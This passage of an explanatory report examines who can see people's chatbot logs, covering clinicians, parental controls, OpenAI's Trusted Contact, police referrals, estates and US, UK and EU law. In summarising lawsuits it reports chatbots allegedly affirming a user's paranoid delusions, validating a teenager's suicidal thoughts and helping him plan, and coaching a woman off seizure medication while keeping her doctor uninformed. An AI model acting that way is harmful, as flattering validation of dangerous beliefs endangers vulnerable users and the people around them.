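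Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, proposes that AI companies, like clinicians, should have a duty to protect or warn. This would not relieve clinicians of their own duty.

#### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Patients' right to a copy of their data under GDPR also covers a log that a clinic holds, and GDPR has no separate category for psychotherapy notes. In the UK, a clinic can withhold health data if releasing it would be likely to cause serious harm to the patient or someone else. The right to erasure generally doesn't extend to records that professionals need for care, and NHS mental health services normally keep their records for 20 years. UK doctors may share confidential information without consent to protect other people from death or serious harm, and can act in the best interests of a patient who lacks capacity.

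### Routes from the company to the clinician

A patient who is willing to share a log usually has to bring it to the clinic herself. The health features that consumer chatbots gained in early 2026 mostly import medical records into the chatbot rather than send logs to clinicians. She can ask ChatGPT for a summary to take to an appointment, but the summary comes from the same system whose replies the doctor may need to check. If ChatGPT has agreed for a month that a patient doesn't need his medication, its summary may present this as his considered decision. A doctor who receives a summary should ask to see a few of the original exchanges.

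A clinic that supplies the chatbot has a much better way to obtain logs, through the kind of contract that could have let Nico's care team see his chats. The clinic can tell patients, before they type anything, who will read their logs. Some patients would then share their worst thoughts only with ordinary ChatGPT.

Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, forbids suppliers of mental health chatbots to sell to third parties, or share with them, a Utah user's identifiable health information or anything the user provides to the chatbot. The law makes exceptions for health information that a health care provider requests with the user's consent, information sent to the user's health plan at the user's request, and sharing with contractors who help run the chatbot.

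The exception for providers is narrower than it first appears:

- It allows the supplier to share but does not require it. A company that ignores a psychiatrist's request breaks nothing in this law.
- It covers health information but does not mention user input. Health information means anything that relates to a person's physical or mental health, which would include most of a conversation about depression. A supplier could still argue that it must hold back messages about the user's job or marriage, although a therapist may need those to make sense of the rest.
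- It names providers and health plans but not relatives or friends. A user who wants her sister to read the log would have to give her a copy herself.

The law also covers few chatbots. It applies to a chatbot that holds conversations like those with a licensed therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. This clearly includes an app sold as an AI therapist but probably not ordinary ChatGPT, though someone could argue that it does because so many people use ChatGPT for these purposes. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

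Utah's legislature considered a bill with broader rules for companion chatbots in 2026. According to the Better Utah Institute, it passed the House 68 to 1 and failed in the Senate on March 5. The 2025 exception would be more useful if it required suppliers to answer requests that patients have consented to within a few days and to send both sides of the conversation. For now, the patient's own export is quicker and more complete.

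### Volume and liability

A clinician with twenty minutes for each patient can't read a log as long as Allan Brooks's, which has a million words and would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading only the last few messages could mislead because, as Morrin and colleagues argue, risk often builds up over a long dialogue without any single turning point.

The patient and clinician can agree on a question first and read only the relevant messages. If they want to know why the patient stopped her medication, they can search the export for the drug's name and read the exchanges around each result. If they want to know when she became ill, the clinician can sample a few nights from before, during and after the change in her condition. A hospital could also have an AI model sort the messages under a HIPAA contract, but staff would still need to read the passages it picked and would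 not know what it had missed. Clinicians should not paste a patient's log into a personal chatbot account.

Doctors also fear being sued over a warning they held but did not read. Suppose a clinic accepts an export of 9,000 messages. The psychiatrist reads about 200 of them, and a week later the patient takes an overdose she had described in one of the unread messages. A US malpractice court would ask what a reasonably careful psychiatrist would have done, but expert witnesses would have little settled practice on chat logs to describe. So psychiatrists have some reason to avoid taking the file.

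Clinicians already manage the same risk with other records. Patients arrive with boxes of old hospital notes, and nobody expects a doctor to read every page before prescribing, but ignoring a page the patient had pointed out would look bad. Similarly, if a patient says he wrote something frightening to a chatbot on Tuesday, the clinician has to read that day's log. She can limit the risk by taking only the dates she needs, recording what she read and why, and telling the patient in writing that the clinic does not monitor his chats.

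Refusing to look at a patient's log also carries risk. Hyler expects lawyers to scrutinize psychiatrists' records more closely as cases against chatbot companies proceed, and thinks notes on a patient's AI use could help demonstrate diligence. He also expects malpractice insurers to encourage such notes. If asking about chatbots becomes routine, a psychiatrist who never asked may find it harder to defend their care than one who asked, read a sample and recorded its limits. These are a psychiatrist's informed predictions, not court rulings.

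### Pressure and trust

Patients do not always feel free to refuse when a clinician asks to see their logs. A patient detained on a ward knows that the person asking also decides when he can go home. A parent in a custody dispute may fear that refusing will look bad. These patients may hand over years of private conversation because they think they must.

Clinicians can reduce the pressure on a patient to share a log by telling the patient that leave and discharge do not depend on it, asking for one conversation instead of an export, and never asking for a password. Wards can also limit a patient's use of a chatbot without reading the log. The London hospital's care plan for the man who had refused olanzapine included "no ChatGPT", and he later agreed to continue the restriction at home. He now thinks the chatbot amplified his ideas, and says he ignored his family, friends and doctors while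 he was attached to it.

Reading a patient's logs can also weaken the privacy that leads people to confide in chatbots. Kahlon and colleagues describe a person who began to censor what they wrote after a chatbot's safety messages interrupted them. Knowing that a doctor will read the log might have a stronger effect.

Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, instead sees an advantage, telling Michigan Public that talking about chatbot use can let a therapist hear what the patient would not otherwise volunteer. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on who controls the log. A patient who picks a conversation and scrolls through it on her own phone keeps most of her privacy, but she would lose nearly all of it if her clinic requested a full export at every intake. The advice to invite patients to share rests on expert opinion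 and a few cases. Researchers have not yet shown that it improves outcomes, which is a good reason to keep requests small and occasional. If a patient declines, the clinician should record the refusal in one plain line, without guessing what the patient might be hiding.

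## What parents and chosen contacts can see while the user is alive

Clinicians usually see a log because the patient shows it to them. Parents and friends can also ask the user to show them a log, but some companies send them information directly. A company can share nothing, send an alert or a summary of topics or time spent, or open the full transcript.

Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks a chatbot whether her mother's sleeping pills could kill her. Her mother would learn from an alert that the girl may be thinking of harming herself. She might learn from a summary that the girl asked about health that week, or that she spends four hours a day on the app. She would learn about the pills only from the transcript, which would also include everything the girl had written that month about her friends, a boy she likes and her mother.

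### What parents of teenagers can see now

Most parental controls give parents an alert or a summary, and they usually depend on the teenager's cooperation.

| Service | What a parent can see | What the teenager knows | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, linked accounts | Alerts about serious self-harm, signs of disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Accepts the link and can see the settings | Either side; the parent hears if the teenager unlinks |
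| Meta AI, supervised accounts | Up to ten topics from the past seven days, and alerts about suicide or self-harm | Agrees to supervision and sees the same topics | Either side; the other is told |
| Character.AI | Weekly email with time spent and favorite characters | Starts the report and enters the parent's address | The teenager can ask to stop |
| Google, supervision added to a teenager's account | Which apps the teenager uses and for how long | Google explains the parent's powers to the teenager | A parent, by signing in or entering a code |

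OpenAI introduced its parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory, and stop OpenAI from training models on the teenager's chats, which it otherwise does by default. A parent who receives an alert can't get the transcript, even from OpenAI's support staff. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, so if the parents are separated, only one of them gets the alerts. The link ends when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older.

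The alerts have expanded since the launch. Moon (2026) reported in July, in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, that OpenAI would notify linked parents when a teenager breaks its rules on violence. In August the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for 13- to 17-year-olds with stricter defaults. It still offers parents only what Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT for Teens refuses to do kids' homework*, calls "limited safety alerts".

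Meta gives parents more regular information, but much of it is too vague to help. *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (Meta, 2026) announced summaries of the topics teens discuss with its AI in April. Meta extended them to its separate Meta AI app in October, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). Parents see a topic even if the chatbot declined to answer the question.

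Meta's topic labels are too broad to show parents what a teenager asked. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that when a teenager asks about one sub-topic, the parent sees the main topic with all its possible sub-topics. A boy who asks about a sprained ankle and a boy who asks about heroin withdrawal would both appear under "Health and Well-being", which covers physical health, emotional health, healthcare, and substance use and recovery. A question about a friend's quarrel with his brothers appears under "Relationships", alongside "self-identity" and "relationship struggles". A father could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either entry. Meta's advice to look at the topics together with the teenager is sensible, because only the teenager can explain them.

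Character.AI's weekly report shows parents a child's average daily time on the service, the characters the child talks to most, and the time spent with each, according to *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (Waters, 2025). It leaves out the content of the chats, and the sign-up screen told teenagers that "your chat content will stay private", according to Futurism. Time can be a useful warning sign, because a parent who learns that her son spends three hours a day with one character has a reason to ask about it. But the teenager has to turn on the report, and a teenager who is hiding something probably won't. The report also matters less now that under-18s can't hold open-ended chats on the service.

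Parents often don't use these tools. Meta says the number of US teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but doesn't give the totals. The number was probably low to begin with, since the Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had supervision turned on at the end of 2022.

Most parents today could read a full transcript only by using the teenager's unlocked phone. No company setting prevents this or notifies the teenager.

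### Younger children

US law gives parents of children under 13 much more access. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, which the FTC enforces, requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The parent can ask what kinds of information the service has collected, review that information, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The service must check that the person asking is the parent. The rule applies to services aimed at children and to others that actually know a user is under 13.

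The rule covers information collected from the child, which should include the child's messages if the company stores them with an account. It is less clear whether the rule covers the chatbot's replies, which a worried parent may need more.

Google offers Gemini to some under-13s through Family Link, its parental control app. According to Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13*, a parent can reset the child's password, sign in to the account, and read, export or delete its contents. However, Google doesn't offer under-13s the "Keep Activity" setting, which normally saves Gemini chats to the account. If Google therefore keeps a child's chats only as long as temporary ones, up to 72 hours, a parent who signs in won't find any older conversations. Google emails the parent once, when the child first uses Gemini, and the parent can turn Gemini off at any time.

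Most general chatbots don't accept users under 13, but some children lie about their age. If a father finds that his 11-year-old has a ChatGPT account and reports her age, OpenAI will probably close the account and delete the chats. He should export the log with her first, or ask for a copy in his report.

Parents' federal right to review ends when a child turns 13. Under Google's notice, children can also choose at that age to manage their accounts without supervision, though the age varies by country.

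Parents in the United Kingdom and the European Union have no equivalent automatic right at any age. Under GDPR, the right to a copy of the data belongs to the child. The UK regulator advises companies to respond directly to a child who is mature enough to understand the right, and to respond to a parent instead if the child agrees or if that is clearly in the child's best interests. A parent who requests a seven-year-old's logs should therefore get them, but probably won't get a 15-year-old's if the child objects.

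### Proposals to open teenagers' chats

The U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Cruz, Brian Schatz and two other senators introduced on April 28, would extend full access to parents of teenagers. It would require companies whose main product is a chatbot to offer "family accounts". Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through such an account. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open any account, and the company would have to offer the parent a family account at that point.

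Through a family account, a parent could read "a full record of the conversations and activity" of the child. The company would also have to supply tools for analyzing that record "at scale", so a father could presumably search two years of chats for his own name. The family account provisions contain no exception for teenagers who are afraid of a parent, and they don't expressly require the company to tell teenagers that a parent can read their record.

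The bill could also cause logs to be lost. Companies would have to close the existing accounts of teenagers whose parents had not consented and delete their data, though the teenager or parent would have 90 days to request a copy. A family that learned about the chatbot after that could no longer request one.

*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), a post on Deeplinks, the blog of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects that the bill would impose the same highly invasive parenting model on families with eight-year-olds and families with 17-year-olds. It also warns that a permanent central record of teenagers' chats would attract hackers and people on the other side of family disputes. The first objection is strong. The second is weaker as stated, because ChatGPT already keeps chats until the user deletes them, and the bill as introduced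 does not set how long companies must keep the record. The new danger would be that a second person could open the record, and a thief or an estranged spouse might guess that person's password.

The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the bill on August 5 after replacing its text with a substitute, so some of these details may have changed. Cruz told the committee that companies would have to notify the parent of a suicidal child who is on a family account (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). In the same session, the committee approved a separate bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit how long companies can keep and use chatbots' memories of children's conversations. Neither bill had become law by late August.

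State laws so far have not required chatbot operators to show parents transcripts. Inside Privacy's *State and federal developments in minors privacy in 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will require operators to give parents of under-18s tools to manage privacy and account settings. Idaho, Nebraska and Iowa will require this for under-13s, and for older children where the risks justify it. A parent could use these tools to limit a chatbot without learning anything the child wrote.

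Florida came closest to giving parents access to the chats. Its Senate Bill 482 would have let consenting parents receive copies of a minor's conversations with companion chatbots, according to The Capitolist's *Senate committee unanimously advances AI Bill of Rights proposal*. The bill died in the Florida House on March 13, 2026. Legislators drafted another version for a special session, but *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, by Gluck and Fryc, lists no Florida law among those enacted by late August.

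### Should parents be able to read a teenager's chats?

Supporters of access point out that parents are responsible for their children and can act in ways a company can't. The mother of the girl who asked about sleeping pills can lock the pills away and sit with her that night. The Raine case supports at least part of this argument. According to the complaint filed by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and nobody told the family.

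That case supports alerts more strongly than transcripts, since one accurate warning would have told his parents what they most needed to know. But an alert leaves out details that may matter immediately. A parent told only of a "serious self-harm concern" doesn't know whether to search the bathroom cabinet or the garage. Companies could fix much of this by stating in the alert whether the teenager had mentioned a method or a date, which would reveal far less than the chat.

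One argument against giving parents transcripts is that some homes are not safe. Most perpetrators in US child abuse statistics are parents. A girl who tells a chatbot that her stepfather touches her would be in much greater danger if he could read it. A gay boy in a hostile family has similar reason to fear his parents reading his conversations. Alerts can also go to the wrong person, because OpenAI's help page describes only one recipient, the linked parent. The reviewers will have read the conversation and could notice that the parent is the danger, so they need somewhere else to send the warning, such as a child protection agency or a second adult the teenager has named.

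The other worry is that teenagers would stop confiding in chatbots. Researchers have not tested this with chatbots and parents, but some older studies are relevant.

The best-designed study concerned doctors. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear different recordings of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5 percent said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39 percent when the doctor didn't mention it. The share willing to return for care rose from 53 to 67 percent. The students were answering about an imaginary visit, and the effect on disclosure was modest. Many teenagers would apparently hold back even with a promise of confidentiality.

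Monitoring can also leave parents knowing less. *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For* (Hawk and colleagues, 2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents for three years, starting when the adolescents were about 13. When the adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents reported knowing less about them a year later. For mothers, the adolescents' growing secrecy partly explained the link.

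*Parental Monitoring and Risk Behaviors and Experiences Among High School Students* (Dittus et al., 2023) reports that, in a 2021 US national survey, students whose parents usually knew where they were and with whom were less likely to report suicidal thoughts, drug use or violence. *Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation* (Stattin and Kerr, 2000), a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds, found that parents learned most of what they knew because their children chose to tell them. The lower risk in the American survey may therefore reflect trust more than surveillance.

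Research on monitoring apps has similar findings, though the cause is less certain. Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Matter of Control or Safety?*, surveyed 215 parents and their teenagers and found that more parental control was associated with more online risks. Parents may have installed the apps because their children were already in trouble. The same group also studied 736 reviews that children and teenagers had posted about 37 such apps, and found that 76 percent gave one star. Angry children are more likely to write reviews, so this is weak evidence of what the average child thinks.

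Together, the studies suggest that teenagers would tell their parents less if parents had routine access to their chat transcripts. They don't show that reading a chat in an emergency does harm. A reasonable rule for teenagers would be to send parents alerts by default and release a transcript only when someone outside the family decides that a serious danger can't be understood without it. Younger children need closer supervision, and the loss of privacy matters less at eight than at 16.

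Letting teenagers unlink their accounts involves a similar trade-off. Critics worry that at-risk teenagers may refuse to link at all, according to the security company Bitdefender. But a teenager who couldn't unlink could open a second account with a false age or use another chatbot, and the parent would then get no alerts at all. OpenAI and Meta tell the parent when a teenager unlinks, which seems a fair compromise because the parent at least knows to ask why.

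### Trusted Contact for adults

Adults can choose their own recipient. OpenAI began to roll out Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026, for adults with personal ChatGPT accounts in most countries. The launch post from OpenAI and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe the process:

1. **Nomination.** The user opens the settings and invites one adult, giving an email address and preferably a phone number.
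2. **Acceptance.** The contact has one week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
3. **Detection.** Automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that indicates a serious safety concern.
4. **Notice to the user.** ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages them to get in touch first, and suggests ways to start.
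5. **Human review.** A small team of specially trained people reads the conversation and decides whether the concern is serious. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. **Message.** The contact receives an email, text, WhatsApp or in-app message. It gives the general reason and asks them to check in, without any chat details.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The feature doesn't work in Business, Enterprise or Edu workspaces, so a student who has named a contact on her personal ChatGPT account isn't covered when she uses her university one.

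The notice to the user is the most debatable step. It respects the user's choice and may prompt them to call the contact themselves, which would be better than an automated message. But someone who has decided to die could remove the contact or turn off their phone, and the message might arrive too late. Since the user chose the contact while well, a setting that let them waive the notice in advance would also respect their wishes. Without the notice, though, people might feel tricked and never use the feature again.

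Trusted Contact covers only suicide. Neither Allan Brooks's delusions nor Ms. A's were chiefly about suicide, so a contact probably wouldn't have been alerted. Brooks's lawsuit asks for alerts about delusional beliefs, but these would be harder to get right because a reviewer can't easily tell a delusion from fiction or an unusual religious belief. An advance statement listing a patient's own warning signs would help, but Trusted Contact has no way to include one.

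A contact who gets a message learns very little from it. The sample message warns that OpenAI's systems may misinterpret a conversation and that the user may not currently feel the way the conversation suggested. It also tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the person safe. A friend in another city may still worry about whether to call the police. Users can make the message much more useful by agreeing beforehand on what the contact should do and telling them who has a spare key and which nurse to call.

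### False alarms and missed cases

OpenAI's launch post, help page and parental controls page give no figures for how many people have named a contact, how many alerts the company has sent, or how many were mistaken.

Automated flags for suicide risk are likely to include many mistakes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 150 of every 100,000. If a system caught 90 percent of them (135 people) and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else (about 1,000 people), only about one flag in eight would be correct. The accuracy figures are invented, but the same problem arises in screening for any rare condition.

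Human reviewers can discard many of the false flags, but a small team can read flagged conversations within an hour only if there are few of them. OpenAI can limit the number by flagging just the clearest cases, but the system will then miss people who express distress indirectly. Reviewers may never see the messages of someone who types "I'm tired of all this" every night for a month.

The available tests of parental alerts are weak. In *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, Nelson (2026) repeatedly tried to trigger an alert by using explicit language from a linked teen account, but received none. She was writing for BrightCanary, which sells a rival monitoring app, and one person's staged messages can't show how often real messages fail to trigger an alert.

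Schools have more experience with this kind of monitoring. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that software scanning students' accounts in Lawrence, Kansas, had raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues, including some triggered by homework. A chatbot company may do better because it has longer conversations to judge from, but parents can still expect some alerts to be wrong.

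Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) openly states that the company alerts parents even when a teenager's intent is ambiguous. A dedicated AI system flags the chats, and staff check every flag. Alerting parents in ambiguous cases makes sense when a false alarm leads to an awkward talk at dinner. A false alarm does much more harm when a parent responds by beating the teenager or confiscating their phone, and Meta can't tell which families would respond this way.

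*Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the experts want OpenAI to prove it can be trusted. OpenAI could easily start by publishing the number of alerts, the share that parents later judged mistaken and the typical delay, none of which would identify anyone.

### Referral to police and emergency services

A company can also contact the authorities. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act allows but doesn't oblige a provider to give the government a user's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure.

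In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy, but would refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. It made an exception for teenagers, saying that it might contact law enforcement if a teenager was in danger and it couldn't reach the parents. Meta is building a way to alert emergency services when a Meta AI chat suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals worldwide in the past year. Meta doesn't say how many of those people police found to be in danger.

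A referral to the police can save someone who lives alone and has already taken an overdose, but it can also send armed officers to the door of a frightened person. About a fifth of the people in the Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States showed signs of mental illness. Officers may go to the wrong house, because an IP address gives only a rough location. A trained crisis team is a better choice where one exists.

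#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees had discussed whether to tell the police. The company decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to harm others, its threshold for contacting them at the time. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

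Critics, including the province's premier, David Eby, argued that OpenAI might have been able to prevent the deaths. The police would have had eight months to act on a report. But officers had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A report would have added to what they knew and might have changed a decision about the guns, but nobody can show that it would have.

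The ban achieved little, as the shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI later found. Closing an account removes a user from the company's view without making anyone else safer, so a company that considers someone dangerous enough to ban for violence should at least have to record its reason if it tells no one.

OpenAI changed its rules within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it would no longer expect a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time before making a referral. It also said that it would have reported the account under the new rules. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized to the town in April. Families of victims have sued the company, alleging that managers overruled safety staff who wanted to alert the police.

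Lowering the threshold for police reports will affect more people who were never going to hurt anyone, such as crime novelists and teenagers venting about a teacher. A police file can follow them for years, and most will never learn what prompted it. The new alerts to parents about violence are a milder response, but only for teenagers with linked accounts. For adults, Trusted Contact covers suicide but not violence, so reviewers who worry that an adult might hurt others must still either tell the police or tell no one.

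## What relatives can obtain after a user dies

After a user dies, they cannot open the account or approve an export. The company holds the log, relatives may not have the user's phone, and few users have said who should read their chats.

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had talked with ChatGPT for months. Both estates have since sued OpenAI, but they don't have the same claim to Soelberg's conversation log.

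### Two estates and one log

Adams's estate had only the several hours of YouTube videos that Soelberg had published of himself scrolling through his chats. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that ChatGPT told him he wasn't mentally ill and affirmed his beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The public chats include no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother. The estate says in its complaint that OpenAI declined to provide the full history. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits.

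The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT never suggested Soelberg speak to a mental health professional, but nobody can establish that from videos he selected himself. What the chatbot wrote about his mother in the last days of her life could matter more than anything in the videos.

The laws on dead users' accounts give rights to the user's own representative. Adams never used ChatGPT, so these laws give her estate no right to the log, and the estate has to get the log through its lawsuit.

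Soelberg's estate is better placed to obtain his logs because its administrator, Emily Lyons, acts in his place. Her lawyers, Hagens Berman, quote ChatGPT telling him that, of a thousand people walking down a street, he was the one who would notice the hidden surveillance equipment. It is unclear whether they have more of the log than the videos show.

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in a California state court in December 2025, and Lyons sued in federal court about three weeks later. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case centers on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while the federal case focuses on the suicide. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the state case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, according to Courthouse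 News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that a chatbot's part in a man's violence toward his mother is not necessarily the same question as its part in his suicide.

That ruling didn't concern the logs, and no ruling on Soelberg's full log appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The state court may deal with the dispute over the log alongside similar ones. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the court has joined the Adams suit with a dozen others, and the Superior Court of California's coordination order, *Order Re* (2026), lists Adam Raine's case among them.

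A ruling in another San Francisco case helps Adams's estate. A woman sued OpenAI in April 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Within days a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. That man was alive and had an interest in his own privacy, so it is hard to see why Soelberg's log should be better protected from the estate of the woman he killed.

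### The Raines already had their son's chats

Adam Raine's parents were able to read his ChatGPT log without OpenAI's permission. After he died in April 2025, his father searched Adam's phone for an explanation and found the chats, and the parents printed more than 3,000 pages of them. They sued that August, for themselves and as their son's successors, and the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* could quote ChatGPT's replies at length. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) summarizes the central allegation that the chatbot validated and encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death.

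OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the complaint's excerpts were selective and needed more context, and it filed the transcripts with the court under seal. It argued that the full history showed ChatGPT directing Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family replies that he got around those responses by saying he was writing a story, an idea they say came from ChatGPT.

OpenAI is right that excerpts can mislead, but so can Soelberg's videos. The company can partly answer the charge of inconsistency, because the Raines were the user's parents and had put his log in dispute themselves, whereas Adams's estate wanted the log of a man it did not represent. That is a good reason for OpenAI to insist on a court order before handing over Soelberg's log, but not to make the estate argue its case without the log.

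Other families have depended on finding the log themselves. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, and about five months later her parents learned that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, died in Seattle in February 2026, probably from uncontrolled seizures. Without her messages, her death might have looked like a medical accident. *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026) reports her parents' allegation that the chatbot coached her to stop her seizure medication rapidly and encouraged her not to tell her doctor. Their suit relies on a review of more than 270,000 messages, according to the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani's *OpenAI berdepan saman baharu susulan kematian pengguna ChatGPT*.

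A relative who can already open the account should request an export at once and avoid sending new messages, which could alter the record and the chatbot's memory. In most US states, someone with legal authority over a dead person's belongings may read files stored on the laptop or phone, including an earlier export of the chats. The law is less clear on whether they may use the dead person's password to log in to the company's servers.

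### Tool, will, terms of service

Relatives who can't open the account have to ask the company. In the United States, the main law on such requests is the 2015 Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. After a death, it applies to the personal representative, either the executor named in the will or an administrator appointed by a court. A parent or spouse has no rights under it until they hold that position.

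For the content of messages, the Act looks for the user's wishes in three places, in this order:

1. **An online tool.** If the company offers a setting for choosing who may see the account's contents, and the user can change that choice at any time, it overrides everything else, including a will.
2. **A will or other record.** If the user didn't use such a tool, or the company has none, the user's instructions in a will, trust, power of attorney or other record count.
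3. **The terms of service.** If the user left no instructions, the company's own terms decide.

Suppose a woman uses a company's tool to name her sister to receive her messages after she dies, and later makes a will that leaves her digital accounts to her husband. The sister gets the messages, because the woman's choice in the tool overrides the will.

Most people leave no instructions, and without them the company can usually refuse to release conversations. The Act requires disclosure of message content only if the user consented or a court directs it, and terms of service rarely give heirs any rights. Under OpenAI's terms, users own what they type and what ChatGPT replies, as between them and the company, but they can't transfer their rights under the terms. Ownership of the text probably doesn't oblige OpenAI to hand over its copy.

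Teenagers are the hardest case. Most states don't let minors make a will, and few 16-year-olds would write down who may read their chats.

A representative can still ask for a "catalogue" of communications, which gives the dates, times and correspondents but not the text. An email catalogue shows whom the dead person was writing to. The correspondent is always the same with a chatbot, but the times could reveal sleepless nights.

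Before releasing content, the company can ask for a court finding that disclosure is lawful and that either the user consented or the estate reasonably needs the content. A claim for the harm the user suffered before death generally belongs to the estate, so a representative could argue that the estate needs the log to pursue it. A relative who only wants to understand what happened can't make that argument. The company also doesn't have to provide anything the user deleted, even if a copy still exists.

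These restrictions cover only the "content of an electronic communication", a phrase the Act borrows from the Stored Communications Act. Other digital assets, such as stored documents, go to the representative unless the user prohibited it or a court directs otherwise. If a chatbot log falls outside the federal law, it probably counts as one of these other assets, which would help the family if the user left no instructions.

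### Does the Stored Communications Act cover chatbots?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts disclosure by companies that let people send and receive messages and by companies that offer the public computer storage or processing. It allows disclosure with consent, but has no exception for subpoenas in civil lawsuits or for bereaved relatives.

Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that a chatbot may well be both kinds of service, because it transmits messages and keeps a history of them. In 2010 a federal court treated private messages on Facebook and MySpace the same way and blocked civil subpoenas for them.

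Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that both the prompts and the replies in a chatbot conversation are protected content, even though only one human takes part. She notes that courts have accepted for over 20 years that data passing between a person's browser and a website is an electronic communication. She also cites a federal warrant to OpenAI that relied on the Act, although she concedes that the agent may have reused a template written for email.

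There are two good arguments that the Stored Communications Act does not bar a chatbot company from disclosing a dead user's conversations. First, the Act protects material held by a storage or processing service only if the company has no authority to look at it for other purposes, and OpenAI trains its models on consumer chats by default. A California appeals court accepted a similar argument against Snap and Meta in 2024, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the decision. Second, the Act allows disclosure with the consent of a message's intended recipient. If the chatbot company is the recipient of the user's messages, as Pfefferkorn's comparison with websites might suggest, it could arguably give that consent itself.

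Perkins Coie advises technology companies, and its *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a 2026 panel thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

In the most recent ruling, on December 3, 2026, the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the dead Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats, which OpenAI wanted kept sealed. Victims of the shooting, their families and the British Columbia government are suing the company. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley found OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

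Corley was deciding only whether documents already in a lawsuit should be public, and OpenAI had to justify keeping them secret. She didn't decide whether a family can demand a log, and other judges don't have to follow her ruling. Still, the ruling makes it harder for OpenAI to refuse a family simply by citing the Act. It could also weaken users' protection against others who want their chats, including the police, whose access a later section covers.

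### Ajemian v. Yahoo

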